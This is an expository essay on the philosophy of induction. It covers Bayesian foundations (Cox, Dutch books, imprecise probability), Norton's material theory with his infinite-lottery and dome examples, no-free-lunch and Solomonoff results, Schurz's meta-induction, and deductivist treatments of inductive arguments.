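F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Multiplication satisfies this equation. Cox proved that any other function that meets his conditions is multiplication in disguise, because one can always rescale the plausibilities so that F becomes multiplication. Applying the same demand for consistency to "not", and rescaling once more if necessary, gives a second rule, that the numbers for A and not-A add up to 1. The whole calculus for finitely many propositions follows from these two rules. So any system that meets Cox's conditions is the probability calculus, perhaps on another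 scale, as Fahrenheit is another scale for temperature. (The proof also needs enough propositions for the plausibilities to fill the range between their extremes. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a small finite system in which it fails.)

Norton objects that any proof that support must be probabilistic has to assume this, or something stronger, in its premises, because the premises of a valid argument are at least as strong as its conclusion. But that is true of every valid proof, and people often accept premises and are then surprised by what follows from them. The objection matters only if nobody would accept the premises of these proofs without already believing that support is probabilistic.

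Norton makes a good case that the Dutch book argument assumes the rules of probability it is meant to prove. If a person makes the same bet on many propositions they regard as alike, such as tosses of similar coins, buyers and sellers will do equally well only if the price equals the proportion of the propositions that turn out true. Proportions automatically obey the rules of probability, so anyone who assumes that every proposition has a fair price has already assumed those rules.

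A person can also decline to name a single price. The statistician Peter Walley pointed out that someone with little information might reasonably pay no more than 20p for a ticket and sell it for no less than 60p. A suitable gap between the two prices protects the person from a Dutch book without committing them to an exact probability. This is one source of the theory of imprecise probabilities, which represents an opinion by a range of numbers or a set of probability functions. For example, if the chemist's prior for wax ranges from 0.02 to 0.10, two matches raise it to between about 0.08 and 0.31.

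Most insurers and futures traders have to name buying and selling prices that are close together. Norton accepts that the betting argument applies to them because of these facts about their business, but he denies that it applies to everyone who weighs evidence.

### A lottery with infinitely many tickets

Norton also looks for cases in which probabilities give the wrong answer. In one, a machine draws one ball from an infinite collection numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, without favouring any. Giving every ball the same probability creates a problem. If each has the same probability above zero, however small, enough of them will add up to more than 1. If each has probability zero, the infinite sum is zero, though the machine is certain to draw a ball.

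De Finetti kept each ball's probability at zero and gave up the rule for adding infinitely many probabilities at once. Others give each ball an infinitesimal probability. Probability theorists still disagree about the rule de Finetti gave up, as Seidenfeld et al. note.

Norton argues that neither repair goes far enough. If the machine favours no ball, then swapping the labels around, without losing or duplicating any, should leave the chances as they were. He calls this label independence. With infinitely many balls, one can repaint the balls numbered 4, 8, 12, 16 and so on as 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, then share out the odd numbers among all the other balls. Every ball still has one label and every label is in use, but the balls that were multiples of four now carry the even numbers. By label independence, an even number and a multiple of four are equally likely.

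No probability can satisfy this. The even numbers consist of the multiples of four and the numbers 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on. Relabelling makes each of these two sets as likely as the even numbers as a whole. If the even numbers have probability p, then p = p + p, so p is zero. But relabelling also makes odd and even equally likely, and every number is one or the other, so p is a half.

Norton concludes that the chances in this lottery are not probabilities and gives the lottery its own calculus. Every infinite set of balls that leaves out infinitely many others has the same middling chance. Finite sets have very small chances, and sets that leave out only finitely many balls have very large ones.

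Jaynes would have refused to start with an infinite set of balls, because he allowed infinite sets into probability theory only as limits of finite ones. He held that the probability of an even number depends on how one approaches the limit. If one lists the balls in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half are even. If one instead follows each even number with the next three odd ones, every ball still appears but only a quarter are even. Norton replies that choosing an order adds something to the problem, since the machine was supposed to treat all numberings alike.

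The philosopher Matthew Parker agrees with Norton about the labels but not about the multiples of four. A bet on "even" wins on every draw where a bet on "multiples of four" wins, and on infinitely many others. Anyone offered both bets at the same price should take "even", but a measure of chance that ranks them equal gives no reason to. Parker (2020), in *Comparative Infinite Lottery Logic*, therefore does not treat chances as quantities and uses only the relation "at most as likely as". This relation is unchanged by relabelling and makes a multiple of four less likely than an even number.

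The drawback is that many outcomes cannot be compared, including odd and even. Norton and Parker (2021), in *An Infinite Lottery Paradox*, set out the choice and leave it open. Norton thinks the preference for "even" comes from experience with finite lotteries, where even numbers come up about twice as often as multiples of four. In his infinite lottery, repeated draws give no reason to expect that ratio. But Parker's argument about the tickets doesn't depend on frequencies, and it looks stronger than Norton allows. It doesn't help the Bayesians, since Parker's relation isn't a probability either. Norton says he would happily accept the relation if the facts of the lottery required it.

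The lottery itself may also be incoherent. Pruss (2020) showed that label independence conflicts with much weaker principles than the addition of probabilities. One of them is that if two incompatible outcomes are each more likely than an impossible one, then "one or the other" is more likely than at least one of them. *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* contains an argument that no fair infinite lottery is coherent, which would leave Norton without a counterexample. The question doesn't affect ordinary inferences, such as those about the melting point of bismuth, but it has some scientific interest. Certain cosmological theories imply infinitely many universes, and cosmologists face much the same difficulty when they ask how probable a universe like ours is.

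### Physical systems without probabilities

Norton (2010), in *There Are No Universal Rules for Induction*, gives an example from ordinary Newtonian mechanics in which a small mass sits motionless at the top of a frictionless dome. For a dome of a particular shape, Newton's equations have many solutions. In one, the mass stays there forever. In the others, it rests for any length of time and then slides off in some direction, though nothing has disturbed it. An infinite row of masses joined by springs can start moving in the same way. The equations allow all these futures but do not assign probabilities to them.

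How strongly, then, does the fact that the mass is at rest now support the claim that it will move within the next second? The obvious model is a radioactive atom, which also has no memory: however long it has survived, its chance of decaying in the next second is the same. The probability that an atom decays within time t is

1 − e^(−t/τ)

where τ is a constant that differs from one kind of atom to another. No other probability law lacks memory in this way, so it is the only candidate for the dome. But someone has to choose τ. If τ is a tenth of a second, the mass is almost certain to move within a second, and if τ is ten seconds the probability is only about 0.095. Nothing in the physics of the dome favours one value over another. For an atom, physicists can look the constant up, and Norton agrees that their degrees of belief should then follow the formula.

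Spreading the probability evenly over all future time doesn't help. The total would be infinite, and motion would be exactly twice as likely in a two-second interval as in a one-second interval, which nothing in the physics supports. Norton instead proposes a logic whose only values are necessary, possible and impossible. Motion in the next second and motion in the next hundred seconds are both possible, and the logic makes no further distinction between them.

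This logic shows what Cox's theorem assumes. In it, the value of "A and B" depends only on the value of B and the value of A given B, as Cox required, and the value of not-A depends only on that of A. But Cox also required the function that gives the value of "A and B" to be strictly increasing, and here it is not. If B is merely possible, then "A and B" is possible whether A is certain or merely possible given B. Someone who thinks that evidence can be too weak to support fine distinctions has no reason to accept that condition.

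A Bayesian can reply that the three values are easy to recover from probabilities by picking any suitable probability function and reading every number strictly between 0 and 1 as "possible". Norton calls this simulation. The numbers still add up, but adding them no longer means anything. A subjective Bayesian can say that the choice of τ expresses an opinion, which evidence will eventually correct. Norton answers that evidence never corrects it, because if the mass hasn't moved after ten seconds, that rules out motion in those ten seconds and has no bearing on later times.

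He adds that records of many other domes would not help either, given that Newton's equations are the whole truth about them. This is hard to accept. Someone who saw a thousand masses slide off after about three seconds would reasonably conclude that the equations were incomplete, and the example rules that out only by stipulation. Parker's point about the tickets also applies here. A mass that moves within the next second also moves within the next year, so a person who has to put a hand on the slope should prefer to keep it there for a second rather than a year. Calling movement "possible" in both cases gives them no reason for that preference.

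Imprecise probabilities seem suited to such cases, since the set of all probability functions can represent complete ignorance, with a range from 0 to 1 for every open question. *Probability Disassembled* (Norton 2006) explains that a single function can't do this because the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1, so a low probability for A means disbelief in A rather than ignorance about it. But if the set includes every function, the prior for wax could be anything between 0 and 1, and the probability could still be anything in that range after two matches or two thousand. To learn from evidence, one has to narrow the range beforehand, and that again takes knowledge of the subject.

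### Where the numbers come from

Norton (2018), in *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, generalises this difficulty. Suppose someone wants the calculus to supply its own priors, without help from chemistry. A substance is either uniform or not, and logic alone gives no reason to favour either possibility, so each gets a prior of 1/2. But dividing "not uniform" into ninety-nine ways the samples might vary, and treating all the possibilities alike, lowers the prior for uniformity to 1/100. Dividing "uniform" instead into ninety-nine possible reasons for the samples to agree raises it to 99/100. After the same two matching samples, the probability of uniformity is 0.8, 0.04 or 0.997, depending on how the possibilities were divided.

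There may be no finest or most natural division to choose. In an example from the mathematician Richard von Mises, a glass holds wine and water, and all anyone knows is that there is at most twice as much of one as of the other. The probability that there is more water than wine is a third if one spreads probability evenly over the ratio of wine to water, from a half to 2, but two thirds if one spreads it evenly over the ratio of water to wine.

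Norton's theorem covers a broad class of calculi, including probability. It assumes that the calculus is complete, meaning that the strength of support between any two propositions depends only on which propositions logically entail which. It also assumes that each strength approaches a limit as one divides the possibilities ever more finely, and that the calculus meets a technical continuity condition. Norton proves that all the strengths then approach the same value, so the evidence supports a certainty no better than a contradiction. A useful calculus must therefore take some of its strengths from outside the calculus.

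Bayesians often explain the preference for simple hypotheses by saying that there are fewer of them. If ten simple hypotheses share a probability of one half and a hundred complicated ones share the other half, each simple one starts ten times as probable as each complicated one. But Norton points out that the probability calculus doesn't require this equal split between the groups. If the probability is spread evenly over all 110 hypotheses, the simple ones have no advantage. He makes the same objection to the simplicity priors that some learning theorists define over all computable hypotheses.

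Few if any Bayesians seem to have answered this theorem in print. They would most likely reply that they never claimed completeness. Deductive logic doesn't supply its own premises either, and nobody thinks that makes it less universal. This reply works well for subjective Bayesians, who use the calculus to test whether a person's opinions are consistent. It helps objective Bayesians less, because they hoped that information alone would fix the prior.

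The comparison with deduction has a limit, though. Deductive logic needs only the premises to determine what follows, but the probability calculus needs a prior as well as the evidence to determine how well the evidence supports a hypothesis, and a prior is already a judgement of support. Subjective Bayesians expect enough evidence to swamp the prior, but for any fixed amount of evidence, some prior is extreme enough to outweigh it. Someone who starts at one in a million for the uniformity of wax will still be below 1 per cent after thirteen matches. Many Bayesians rule out such priors as unreasonable, but on Norton's account they can do so only by relying on what they know about wax.

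### What Norton concedes

John Earman, a philosopher of physics who has written papers with Norton, replied to him in *Quantum sidelights on The Material Theory of Induction* (2020). Earman worked out in detail how Bayesian ideas apply to quantum theory, and complained that Norton "undervalues the Bayesian account of inductive inference". Norton called this "a fair rebuke". He said he respects the "immense utility" of probability, without which modern statistics would be unthinkable, and objects only to the claim that it applies everywhere. Norton added that the probabilities in Earman's example come from the facts of quantum theory.

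Norton concedes a great deal by accepting that probabilities may be the right logic over a very large domain, within which he calls Bayesian analysis "a wonderful instrument". Most people's work doesn't involve cases like the strange lottery and the dome, so in ordinary cases the remaining dispute is largely about who has to justify what. Many Bayesians use probabilities unless someone shows that they don't fit, whereas Norton first wants a positive reason to use them, such as a physical theory that supplies the chances.

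Norton criticizes an argument by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen about why anything exists. Van Inwagen argues that there is only one way for nothing to exist and there are infinitely many ways for something to exist, so if all of them are about equally probable, the probability that nothing exists is zero. Norton thinks that no calculation could establish so much from so little. Many Bayesians would agree and say that van Inwagen chose a bad prior, but to explain why it is bad, they would need to appeal to something besides the probability calculus.

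## What learning theory proves about general rules

The Bayesian chemist needed a prior as well as some melted samples. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a procedure can predict new cases from old ones, has precise results on whether any procedure could predict well from the samples alone. Sceptics about universal rules can point to proofs that no such procedure predicts well in every world. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz relies instead on a proof that one way of combining predictions does almost as well, in any world, as the best method available.

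### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that all learning procedures do equally well on average over all possible situations. A tiny case shows why. Suppose someone sees two bits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences, in pairs that begin the same way:

000 and 001; 010 and 011; 100 and 101; 110 and 111

The eight three-bit strings form four pairs, each sharing the same first two bits but differing in the third. Any rule that predicts the third bit from the first two is right for one string in each pair and wrong for the other, so it is right for four of the eight. For example, "repeat the second bit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and "switch from the second bit" is right for the other four.

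In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) work through a version in which the rule must predict all three bits, one at a time. There are 128 such rules. Of the eight possible sequences, each rule makes no mistakes on one, one mistake on three, two mistakes on another three, and three mistakes on the last.

Wolpert's theorem extends this to procedures that learn to put cases into two classes. Averaged over every possible way of classifying the cases it hasn't seen, each procedure gets half of those cases wrong. On this average, cross-validation, the standard practice of setting some data aside and choosing whichever method predicts it best, does no better than choosing the method that predicts it worst.

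This result is unremarkable because the average counts all eight sequences equally, which assumes that after 00 the third bit is as likely to be 1 as 0. With longer sequences, the same would be true even after a thousand zeros. Under that assumption, the past carries no information about the future, so nobody can learn anything from it.

Wolpert replied that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that the real world favours it, and that averaging over all ways of weighting the sequences gives the same result. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average assumes equal weights again, this time for the weightings themselves, and that Wolpert had to justify the equal weights in the first place. They seem to be right. Some earlier critics had accepted Wolpert's demand and conjectured that the world contains strong regularities, which led them back to Hume's problem.

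A weaker result, which doesn't rely on averaging, is that any procedure that uses only data will do badly in some situation where another procedure does well. In a standard textbook version, a learner sees at most half of the possible cases and has to guess the rest. For any such learner, some way of classifying the cases makes its expected error at least a quarter, while another learner that happens to favour that classification from the start makes no errors.

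### Putnam's diagonal argument

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had proved something similar in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is an infinite sequence of bits on which it is wrong every time. Each bit in the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor outputs when given the bits before it.

For example, suppose the predictor picks whichever bit has been more common so far, and 1 if there is a tie. It first predicts 1, so the first bit is 0. Now 0 is more common, so it predicts 0 and the next bit is 1. That makes a tie, so it predicts 1 and the next bit is 0. The sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which is an easy pattern to continue.

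The spoiling sequence is computable, because a computer can run the predictor and reverse its answers. So some other program predicts the sequence perfectly. A better predictor can also handle this sequence, but Putnam's construction then produces a new sequence that defeats that predictor.

Putnam's argument rules out a computable rule that learns every computable pattern, but not one that learns every pattern people are likely to meet. It would be a strange coincidence if nature produced exactly the sequence that defeats whatever method scientists happened to be using.

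### Simplicity as a universal preference

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of artificial intelligence research, proposed a universal predictor in the early 1960s. It considers every program that could run on a universal computer, which is a computer that can imitate any other. A program k bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra bit halves the weight. With suitable coding, the weights add up to no more than 1. To predict the next bit, the predictor discards every program whose output disagrees with the bits so far, then chooses the bit with more total weight among the remaining programs.

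Suppose that a program of k bits generates the sequence. Each time the prediction is wrong, the programs that supported it drop out. They held at least half of the total weight, so each mistake at least halves the total. But the total can never fall below 2⁻ᵏ, because the true program has that weight and never drops out. The predictor therefore makes at most k mistakes, however long the sequence.

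This doesn't contradict Putnam, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff's procedure. The procedure would have to determine whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time will eventually print something, and no algorithm can do that in general. A practical approximation is computable, so Putnam's construction defeats it.

The procedure also depends on the choice of computer. If a second computer needs 1,000 extra bits to imitate the first, a program of 100 bits on the first may need 1,100 on the second, and the limit on mistakes rises accordingly. The difference between any two computers is a fixed number of bits, so it matters less as data accumulate, but there is no upper limit on how large it can be. On most computers, "always green" is a shorter program than "green until 2100, then blue". One can design a universal computer on which the reverse is true, and on that computer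 Solomonoff's procedure predicts that emeralds first examined in 2100 will be blue.

Solomonoff's proposal requires choosing a computer only once, for all subjects, whereas a Bayesian's prior for wax covers only wax. This makes the proposal the closest thing to a universal rule of induction. But it helps least when data are few, as they were for Curie, who had only a few specks of radium chloride.

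Some researchers think a preference for simplicity also explains why neural networks predict new data well even when they have enough adjustable numbers to memorise their training data. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis reported in 2018 that a small network with its numbers set at random computes simple functions far more often than complicated ones. In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that data from very different subjects are simple in much the same way, which would explain why one kind of network can learn from so many of them. If they are right, a single broad fact about the world supports many inferences, which is closer to Mill's uniformity of nature than to Norton's local facts.

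But the kind of simplicity matters. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, so its output is simple by Solomonoff's measure, yet no practical network can learn to predict it. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish the inference about bismuth from the one about wax, since "all samples melt at 271°C" is no simpler than "all samples melt at 91°C". A defender can say that the preference for simplicity should apply to everything chemists have ever recorded rather than to single sentences, and that the simplest account of all those records would treat elements and mixtures differently. That may well be true, but the domain knowledge then comes from those records.

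### Rules that take an assumption as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a different lesson from these theorems. The theorems apply to procedures that turn data alone into a conclusion, but most procedures people use need a second input, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a model. The model is the set of hypotheses the procedure may choose from, and the user picks it to suit the problem. A Bayesian's prior is another such input, since the calculation cannot begin without one.

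A procedure of this kind can have a guarantee relative to its model. Suppose a model contains a thousand hypotheses, and the procedure chooses the one that makes the fewest mistakes on 10,000 examples. If these examples and new ones come independently from the same source, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the chosen hypothesis will have an error rate on new examples within five percentage points of the best in the model. This holds whatever the hypotheses are about. Choosing the hypothesis that makes the most mistakes has no such guarantee, so the two procedures are not equivalent.

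The guarantee does not establish that the best hypothesis in the model is good. With only ten hypotheses, the margin shrinks from about 4.6 points to 3.5, which is one reason to prefer simple models, but all ten hypotheses might be poor. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes more generally that a user can justify a procedure relative to a model, but that learning theory gives no absolute justification for any model, simple or otherwise.

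On this view, a general procedure relies on local assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recognise that Norton would not accept this, because he rejects every formal scheme, including the Bayesian one. Norton could say that the assumption about a common source is itself a fact about the domain, like the pollster's random selection, and that the rest is deduction. That describes the theorem fairly, but anyone who knows that the assumption holds can apply the same theorem to tides, tumours or tax returns, so it would be odd to deny that it is a general rule.

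### Schurz's prediction game

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought that nobody could prove induction reliable, but that one might prove it would work if anything did. He compared it to an operation that a doctor recommends to a dying patient because nothing else could save him, without knowing whether it will succeed. Reichenbach's rule was to expect the frequency observed so far to continue. This rule will find a stable frequency if events settle down to one, and Reichenbach argued that no method will find one if they don't.

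The last step is wrong, because a clairvoyant might predict events that have no stable frequency. Reichenbach replied that someone using induction would notice the clairvoyant's success and expect it to continue, but he never worked out the details. Schurz worked them out by separating two kinds of induction. Object-induction projects patterns in events, such as sunrises. Meta-induction relies on methods of prediction that have done well in the past.

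The setting is a prediction game, which Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* traces to prediction with expert advice, a part of machine learning. In one example, ten forecasters each announce a chance of rain every morning. They might include a meteorologist, someone who consults an almanac, a psychic and someone who always answers 50 per cent. The meta-inductivist hears all ten and then announces a forecast. In the evening everyone suffers a loss, such as the distance between their forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. There are no assumptions about the weather, which may be random or controlled by an enemy who has studied all the forecasters.

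A meta-inductivist who copies whichever forecaster has done best so far can fail badly. Suppose one forecaster always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the meta-inductivist copies the second when they are tied. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, each forecaster is right half the time, but the meta-inductivist is always wrong, for the same reason as the predictor in Putnam's argument.

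A weighted average avoids this. If method i has a total loss of Lᵢ so far, its weight is

wᵢ = e^(−ηLᵢ)

where η is a positive number that determines how quickly weight moves away from methods that do badly. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, a good choice is about 0.136. A method whose total loss is 20 points lower than another's then has about fifteen times its weight.

The proof follows the sum of the weights. With N methods the sum starts at N, because every method starts with a weight of 1. After T rounds it is at least e^(−ηL\*), where L\* is the total loss of the best method, because that method's weight is part of the sum. The loss must be convex, which means that the loss of an averaged forecast is never more than the average of the separate losses. It follows, by a standard inequality, that a round in which the meta-inductivist loses m multiplies the sum by at most e^(−ηm + η²/8).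 If M is the meta-inductivist's total loss, then

e^(−ηL\*) ≤ N × e^(−ηM + Tη²/8)

and taking logarithms gives

M − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T). Dividing by T then gives a limit on the regret per round, which is how much worse the meta-inductivist does than the best method:

(M − L\*)/T ≤ √(ln N / 2T)

For ten methods over 1,000 rounds, this limit is 0.034. If the best forecaster is off by 0.20 on average, the meta-inductivist is off by no more than 0.234. Choosing η this way requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz 2024) uses a version that adjusts η during the game. Its limit is 1.77√(ln N / T), or about 0.085 in the same case. Both limits shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

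All of this is consistent with the earlier theorems. Averaged over all possible sequences, with distance as the loss, the meta-inductivist's loss is a half, the same as every other method's. Schurz's result compares the meta-inductivist with the other methods in the pool on the sequence that actually occurs. Some program predicts the sequence on which the meta-inductivist fails, but that program may not be in the pool.

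The theorem depends on averaging. It fails if forecasters may only answer 0 or 1, because an adversary could then always choose the opposite outcome. Schurz's solution is a group of meta-inductivists whose answers together approximate the average.

### From combining methods to trusting induction

Schurz's defence of induction starts with the theorem and then adds the observation that object-induction, the projecting of observed patterns, has so far predicted better than divination, guesswork and the other alternatives. Since meta-induction favours methods that have predicted well, Schurz concludes that people are justified in continuing to favour object-induction.

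Using past success alone to justify following track records would be circular, as Hume argued about induction. A believer in counter-induction, which predicts the opposite of what has happened before, could argue just as well that it will soon succeed because it has always failed. Schurz claims to avoid the circle by using a theorem to justify following track records.

Sterkenburg (2019), in a companion paper also called *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, objected that the theorem assumes a fixed pool of methods, while people keep inventing new ones. Schurz responded in *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) by extending the theorem to pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. Some such restriction is necessary because if the number of methods doubles every round, ln N grows in proportion to T and the regret limit never shrinks. A pool of 2ᵀ methods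 could also contain one for each possible sequence of T bits, so one of them would be right every time by luck. Since people cannot keep track of exponentially many methods, Schurz's reply seems good enough.

The second step has drawn more serious objections. Sterkenburg noticed that it requires object-induction to have done much better than other methods, not just somewhat better. Meta-induction gives some weight to every method that has done reasonably well, so its forecasts match those of object-induction only if object-induction has nearly all the weight. Even then, Sterkenburg argues, this justifies following object-induction for now, not adopting it as a general policy.

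Schurz accepts that new evidence could overturn the justification, but says the same is true of any scientific theory. He gives more weight to the complaint that the theorem covers only the next event, and he extends the game to forecasts of distant events, which allows him to defend some generalisations. He admits that laws meant to hold forever need further principles, so the theorem doesn't cover every conclusion that physicists draw.

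Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, denies that object-induction gets even a temporary justification. The argument for one assumes that if a method is justified, any other method that gives nearly the same answer on some occasion is also justified on that occasion. But a coin toss might happen to agree with a careful scientific calculation, and that would not justify tossing the coin. Henderson adds that object-induction works, when it does, because of how the world is, whereas meta-induction's success depends on object-induction's. Justification should therefore pass from object-induction to meta-induction, if it passes between them at all.

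In *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023), Schurz agreed that this assumption is too strong but replied that a much weaker one is enough. Henderson's example shows that a method isn't good just because it agrees with a justified one. But a person who knew that the coin agreed with the best available forecast would have a reason to act on what the coin showed, and that might be enough for someone who only wants to know what to expect tomorrow.

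Bakshi (2025) raises two further problems in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*. One is the identification problem, which is that someone has to specify which methods count as object-induction before checking their record. Projecting past patterns works for sunrises and the mass of the electron but not for share prices, so counting only the successes would unfairly favor induction.

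The indetermination problem is a version of the grue problem. If the pool contains one method predicting that emeralds will be green and another predicting that they will be grue, the two make the same forecasts until 2100, so they have the same record and equal weights. On the first day of 2100, a meta-inductivist following only these two methods gives green and blue equal chances. The theorem still holds, because one bad day hardly changes an average over many years, but giving green and blue equal chances is not what anyone means by induction.

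Schurz would keep such methods out of the pool because they are more complex as algorithms. Bakshi objects that this assumes the world favours simple methods, which is the kind of inductive assumption Schurz set out to avoid. Schurz has also shown that tracking a few basic methods is enough to keep up, in the long run, with rivals that switch among them, as long as the switches are rare enough. But someone who grew up with "grue" would regard the method that predicts green as the one that switches. This objection is the hardest to answer, because defending ordinary induction requires favouring some methods over others, and the theorem treats them all alike.

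### Local rules below and a universal rule above

Schurz and Paul Thorn, in *The material theory of object-induction and the universal optimality of meta-induction*, propose that Norton's theory and theirs are complementary. They agree with Norton that reliable rules are local at the level of events, but they think one rule is universal at the level of methods. Norton's theory would explain which inductive methods suit a given domain. Meta-induction would supply the justification they think his theory lacks, since they argue that his warranting facts lead to a regress.

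This would also help with the identification problem, but Bakshi argues that the two theories lead to conflicting judgements. Norton judges an inference by the facts, whatever its record, while Schurz judges a method by its record. On Norton's theory, Curie's inference about radium chloride was good from the day she made it because of facts about crystals. It had no record then, so meta-induction could not have favoured it. Schurz also relies on human minds being finite to keep the pool manageable, while on Norton's theory inferences would be good or bad even if there were no people.

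Norton politely declined the proposal. He described the prediction game as an "austere mathematical structure" meant to capture all that matters in the inductive practice of science, and denied that his theory needs outside justification. In his view, the facts that support the periodic table already justify the inferences chemists draw from it.

The conflict is smaller if the theories answer different questions. Norton's theory is about what makes an inference good. Meta-induction is most useful to someone who cannot tell which facts hold but can see who has been right before, like a car owner choosing between mechanics. The owner needs no theory of engines, because the regret limit holds for engines as well as for the weather. But it only limits how far the owner can fall behind the best available mechanic. If none of the mechanics knows anything about engines, the owner can follow the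 rule perfectly and still not get the car fixed.

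## Deductivism and default argument schemes

Many of the procedures that learning theorists study need an assumption about the subject as well as data. Deductivists similarly argue that a good single argument needs no rules except those of deductive logic once someone states its unstated assumption as a premise. Defenders of default schemes also accept non-deductive patterns of argument, but both camps combine general forms with domain knowledge.

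In *For universal rules, against induction*, Worrall (2010) argues that Norton's local inductions must involve general principles if they are any good. He would replace induction with a refined hypothetico-deductive method, in which scientists deduce predictions from a theory and check them.

### Bismuth as a deduction

"This sample of bismuth melts at 271°C, so all bismuth does" is invalid as it stands. A deductivist treats it as an enthymeme, an argument with an unspoken premise, and completes it:

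This sample of bismuth melts at 271°C.  
Bismuth is an element.  
All samples of an element melt at the same temperature.  
Therefore, all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C.

People often leave premises out of their arguments. In *Popper and Hypothetico-deductivism*, the philosopher Alan Musgrave gives the example of someone who argues that American cars are better than Japanese cars, so Cadillacs are better than Japanese cars, without stating that Cadillacs are American. Nobody would invent an "automobile logic" in which the inference is valid without that premise, and Musgrave thinks inductive logic is just as unnecessary.

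The deductivist can complete the wax argument in the same way, by adding the premise that all samples of wax melt at the same temperature. The argument is then valid, like the bismuth argument, but the added premise is plainly false. So the deductivist's rules are universal, but we still need chemistry to tell which of the two added premises is true.

Even in the bismuth example, the added premise isn't quite true, because sulphur has more than one solid form and they melt at different temperatures. A deductivist can narrow the premise to "All samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature", which is true at ordinary pressure as far as anyone knows. But a chemist who had melted only a few samples could not have been certain of it.

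Deductive logic does at least limit how uncertain the conclusion can be, given how uncertain the premises are. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so its probability of being false is no greater than the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false. If the chemist is 99 per cent sure of the measurement and 98 per cent sure that samples of bismuth agree, the conclusion is at least 97 per cent probable. The same calculation works in any subject, but the chemist needs knowledge of chemistry to arrive at the 98 per cent.

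Leo Groarke, a Canadian philosopher, defended deductivism in the 1990s as a way to analyse everyday arguments. On his approach, someone who surveys some of a university's students and draws a conclusion about all of them is committed to the claim that the sample is representative. Writing that claim down gives a critic something definite to dispute, whereas calling the argument "fairly strong" does not.

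In *How To Do Without Inductive Logic*, Musgrave (1999) uses general principles about reasonable belief as the missing premises, and changes the conclusion from "P" to "it is reasonable to believe P". For inference to the best explanation, the principle is roughly that it is reasonable to believe a satisfactory explanation of a fact if no available rival explains it better. Suppose that the galaxies' movement away from us explains their red shift satisfactorily, and better than any available rival. It follows deductively that it is reasonable to believe that the galaxies are moving away. This conclusion could be true even if the galaxies were standing still, because Musgrave holds that a reason for believing something need not show that it is true, or even probable.

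Musgrave denies that such principles are true by definition, which would make the problem of induction too easy. But if being the best available explanation doesn't make a hypothesis more likely to be true, it is hard to see why it makes believing the hypothesis reasonable. If it does make the hypothesis more likely, Musgrave's principle is a universal rule of induction stated as a premise, and Norton can ask whether it holds in every subject.

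### Repairing bad arguments

Adding premises to make an argument valid can seem too easy. Magnus (2008) points out in *Demonstrative Induction and the Skeleton of Inference* that anyone can make any argument valid by adding that if its premises are true, so is its conclusion. For example, "The moon is full tonight, so the bank will fail tomorrow" becomes valid if we add "If the moon is full tonight, the bank will fail tomorrow."

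A deductivist can reply that validity alone was never supposed to make an argument good. The repaired argument about the bank has an absurd premise, which the repair has made explicit. To be good, a repaired argument also needs some reason to accept the added premise apart from wanting the conclusion.

Dorling (1973) made this requirement more precise in *Demonstrative Induction*, which studies arguments in physics that deduce a theory from one of the facts it explains. The simplest deduce a generalisation from a single instance. The added premise must not imply the generalisation by itself, and it must be more credible than the generalisation. "All samples of an element melt at the same temperature" would pass, except that samples of sulphur can melt at different temperatures. It doesn't by itself imply that bismuth melts at 271°C, and chemists can test it on tin and copper without melting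 any more bismuth. The premise about the moon and the bank has no such support.

For some good arguments, though, there is no suitable premise to add. Ten tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly include a head. Making this a deduction would require the premise that the ten tosses won't all be tails, which just restates the conclusion. A deductivist can instead deduce that a head is 99.9 per cent probable and add, in Musgrave's manner, that it is reasonable to expect anything so probable. That makes the argument valid, but a person who expects a head is just as likely to be wrong as before.

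A valid argument with a well-chosen premise may also fail to support the claim people most want to know about. In 1857 the naturalist Philip Gosse, whose book Worrall cites, argued that God had created the rocks with fossils already in them. Given that assumption, a fossil fish in a quarry implies that God put it there. The deduction is valid, but the fish is no reason to believe Gosse's assumption.

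Magnus takes a rule for such cases from Worrall's earlier papers. When scientists use data to fill in a detail of a theory they already accept, the data can support that detail conclusively, but only for people who accept the theory. Measurements of the gravitational constant are an example. The theory itself gains support when it predicts something that scientists didn't use to construct it. Worrall's rule is universal, since it applies to geology as much as to astronomy, but it is about support and isn't part of deductive logic. Magnus objects that the rule doesn't specify how much support is enough for scientists to accept a theory. It also isn't always clear whether a new idea fills in a detail of an old theory or is a new theory.

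### How close deductivism is to Norton's theory

Norton came to the material theory by studying arguments like Dorling's, and he counts Newton's deduction of the inverse square law as a limiting case of induction. In another of his cases, from quantum physics, Max Planck explained in 1900 how a hot body's radiation is spread over frequencies by supposing that energy comes in separate packets. Some other hypothesis might have worked just as well. But in the early 1910s Paul Ehrenfest and Henri Poincaré showed that, given what physicists already accepted about heat, the measurements implied that energy comes in packets.

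Skeels notes in *A Tale of Two Nortons* that many readers have concluded that Norton turns all inductions into deductions. Norton's answer for Curie's crystals is that the warranting fact allows exceptions, and this answer also applies to bismuth. He points out in *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction* (2009) that some elements have several forms, and anyone who generalises about bismuth risks it being one of them.

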